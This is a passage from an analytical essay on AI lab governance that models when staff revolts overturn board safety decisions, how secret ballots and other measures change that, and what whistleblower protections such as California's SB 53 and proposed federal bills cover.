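A public list of signatures shows staff how the revolt is going and shows managers who joined it. A secret ballot hides both, so nobody can reward or punish people for their votes. k, g and p therefore all fall to about zero, the formula for θ* no longer applies, and each person can vote for the outcome they prefer.

Central banks keep a similar list secret. The US Federal Reserve waits about two years before naming the banks that borrowed from its emergency lending window, because depositors might rush to withdraw their money from any bank named. Secrecy did not remove this fear during the crisis of 2007 and 2008, when many banks paid more to borrow elsewhere. Staff might also doubt that a ballot was secret, especially if the company ran it on its own computers.

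Labour disputes provide closer evidence. Since 1984, British unions have had to win a secret ballot before calling a lawful strike. Members have usually voted for action, but unions have often used the result to bargain instead of striking. A ballot can therefore replace a damaging confrontation with a negotiation, but it doesn't guarantee that the board will win.

The wording of the questions matters too. Campbell might have voted against Altman's return if she had been sure that everyone would stay, and for it if she expected an exodus. A ballot could separate the two by asking three questions:

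1. Should the board reverse its decision?
2. Would you leave if it did not, whatever your colleagues did?
3. Would you leave if most of your colleagues did?

If 20 per cent answered yes to the second question and 90 per cent to the third, a decision with a strength of 0.5 would be safe unless people expected an exodus. Publishing that result might calm staff, since few of them want to go, or alarm them, since nearly everyone would follow a crowd. The board should decide before the vote what it will publish, because staff would take a change of plan as a sign that the result was bad.

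Staff could also still circulate a letter despite a ballot. American law protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, so a lab that banned letters could end up in court and look afraid of its staff.

### A package, starting from a job offer to everyone

The lab formula can show how several measures work together. Suppose, as before, that a rival has offered everyone a job, so any decision with a strength below 0.90 is overturned. The board is considering four decisions with the strengths assumed earlier: a long pause (0.4), removing the chief executive (0.5), withholding a model (0.6) and blocking a contract (0.7). For simplicity, assume staff face the same costs and rewards in each case.

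| Measures in place | k | g | p | c | θ* | Decisions that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | None |
| The rival agrees not to hire en masse | 1.75 | 3 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Contract |
| As above, and the share sale is guaranteed | 1.75 | 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Contract, model, chief executive |
| As above, and the board's reasons persuade 10% of staff never to join | 1.75 | 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.38 | All four |

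In the last row, only 90 per cent of staff might join, so θ* is 0.9 × 0.42, or 0.38.

The package depends heavily on the first measure. If another company makes the same offer the next day, k returns to 0.5. θ* is then 0.75 and all four decisions fall, even with the share sale guaranteed and 10 per cent of staff persuaded. If reserves of money and computing power had also added 0.1 to the strength of each decision, only the blocked contract would survive.

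The job offer also determines whether a favourable report helps. Suppose an independent investigator's report puts the decision's strength at 0.70 with a precision of 10, and private signals have a precision of 25. With a cost ratio of 0.58, the report lowers θ* from 0.42 to about 0.06. With a cost ratio of 0.10, it raises θ* from 0.90 to 0.98, much as the mildly favourable press report did in the earlier example. A board facing the lower cost ratio would do better to publish reasons for agreeing with the decision than evidence of its own determination.

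### What if the staff are right?

Most of these measures would protect a bad decision as well as a good one. A board may be wrong about a risk, or may rely on an executive with a grudge. Staff often know more about a model than the directors do, and they have also used their influence for safety. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, who used the statement to argue for a bill on monitoring AI that improves itself. A lab that made staff revolts impossible would remove one of the few checks on its managers.

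A self-fulfilling revolt is a poor check because its success depends on what staff expect of one another and only loosely on whether the board is right. Designs should therefore be judged by whether they treat right and wrong decisions differently. For example, if a board takes ten safety decisions, seven of them right, and staff would overturn 60 per cent of either kind, they would overturn about four right decisions and about two wrong ones.

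| | Right decisions overturned (of 7) | Wrong decisions overturned (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Measures that cut all revolts to 20% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Measures that cut revolts to 20% only when the board is right | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Both sets of measures protect 2.8 right decisions on average, but the first also protects 1.2 wrong ones. If only three of the ten decisions were right, the first set would protect 1.2 right decisions and 2.8 wrong ones. How much a lab should deter revolts therefore depends on how often its board is right, which the board is badly placed to judge.

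Published reasons, independent investigations and secret ballots help staff judge the board's decision. They make a revolt less likely if the board has a good case, and may make one more likely if it doesn't. Agreements not to criticise the company, bans on staff letters and punishments for signing them only silence staff. Unclear rules, which Korbak and colleagues complained about after OpenAI dismissed them, do the same.

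Guaranteed equity, reserves and limits on mass hiring fall between these groups. They leave staff free to speak, but they weaken revolts against good and bad decisions alike. A lab that adopts them should also give someone outside the board the power to reopen a decision, and should let the protections expire after a few months. A pass-or-fail verdict may be the best way to stop a run, but staff have to trust the examiner, whereas a detailed report lets them check the reasoning.

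### What the law protects

In June 2024, soon after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking for a safer way to raise concerns. In the letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They also doubted that a company's own governance arrangements could overcome its financial incentives.

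The letter asked companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity
- to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff raise concerns publicly, so long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

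In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Newton pointed out that the signatories offered few details. The only specific complaint in the press coverage was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton thought confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. The fourth commitment would keep disputes inside the company as long as its channels worked, which would reduce leaks without forbidding them.

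California adopted part of this programme in September 2025 through a law called SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Developers of frontier models may not retaliate against employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

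That last rule matters because outsiders can rarely tell why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the two events were unrelated, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

SB 53 has large gaps. It treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that courts may have to decide which employees count as responsible for safety incidents, that contractors have no protection, and that the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had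 narrowed eligibility for protection. However, all employees are protected if they report a breach of the law, and a large developer breaches SB 53 if it ignores its own published safety framework. An employee who learned that the company had skipped a model review required by that framework could therefore report it and be protected.

In August 2026, federal protection was still only a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover warnings of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, a much lower threshold than California's. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues thought was the rules' best chance of reaching a vote. The amendment would protect contractors too. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found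 in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the original bill might leave out outside evaluators and employees who report breaches of state AI laws. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, combined whistleblower protection with a three-year limit on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

SB 53 would not protect an employee who leaked a story to a newspaper or signed a letter against the board, so it offers little to either side once a revolt has begun. It could matter more beforehand, if directors regularly receive anonymous reports from many employees. They could then check a case that rests largely on one executive's evidence, as the case against Altman did, before acting on it. They would also have some warning of how the rest of the staff saw the danger.
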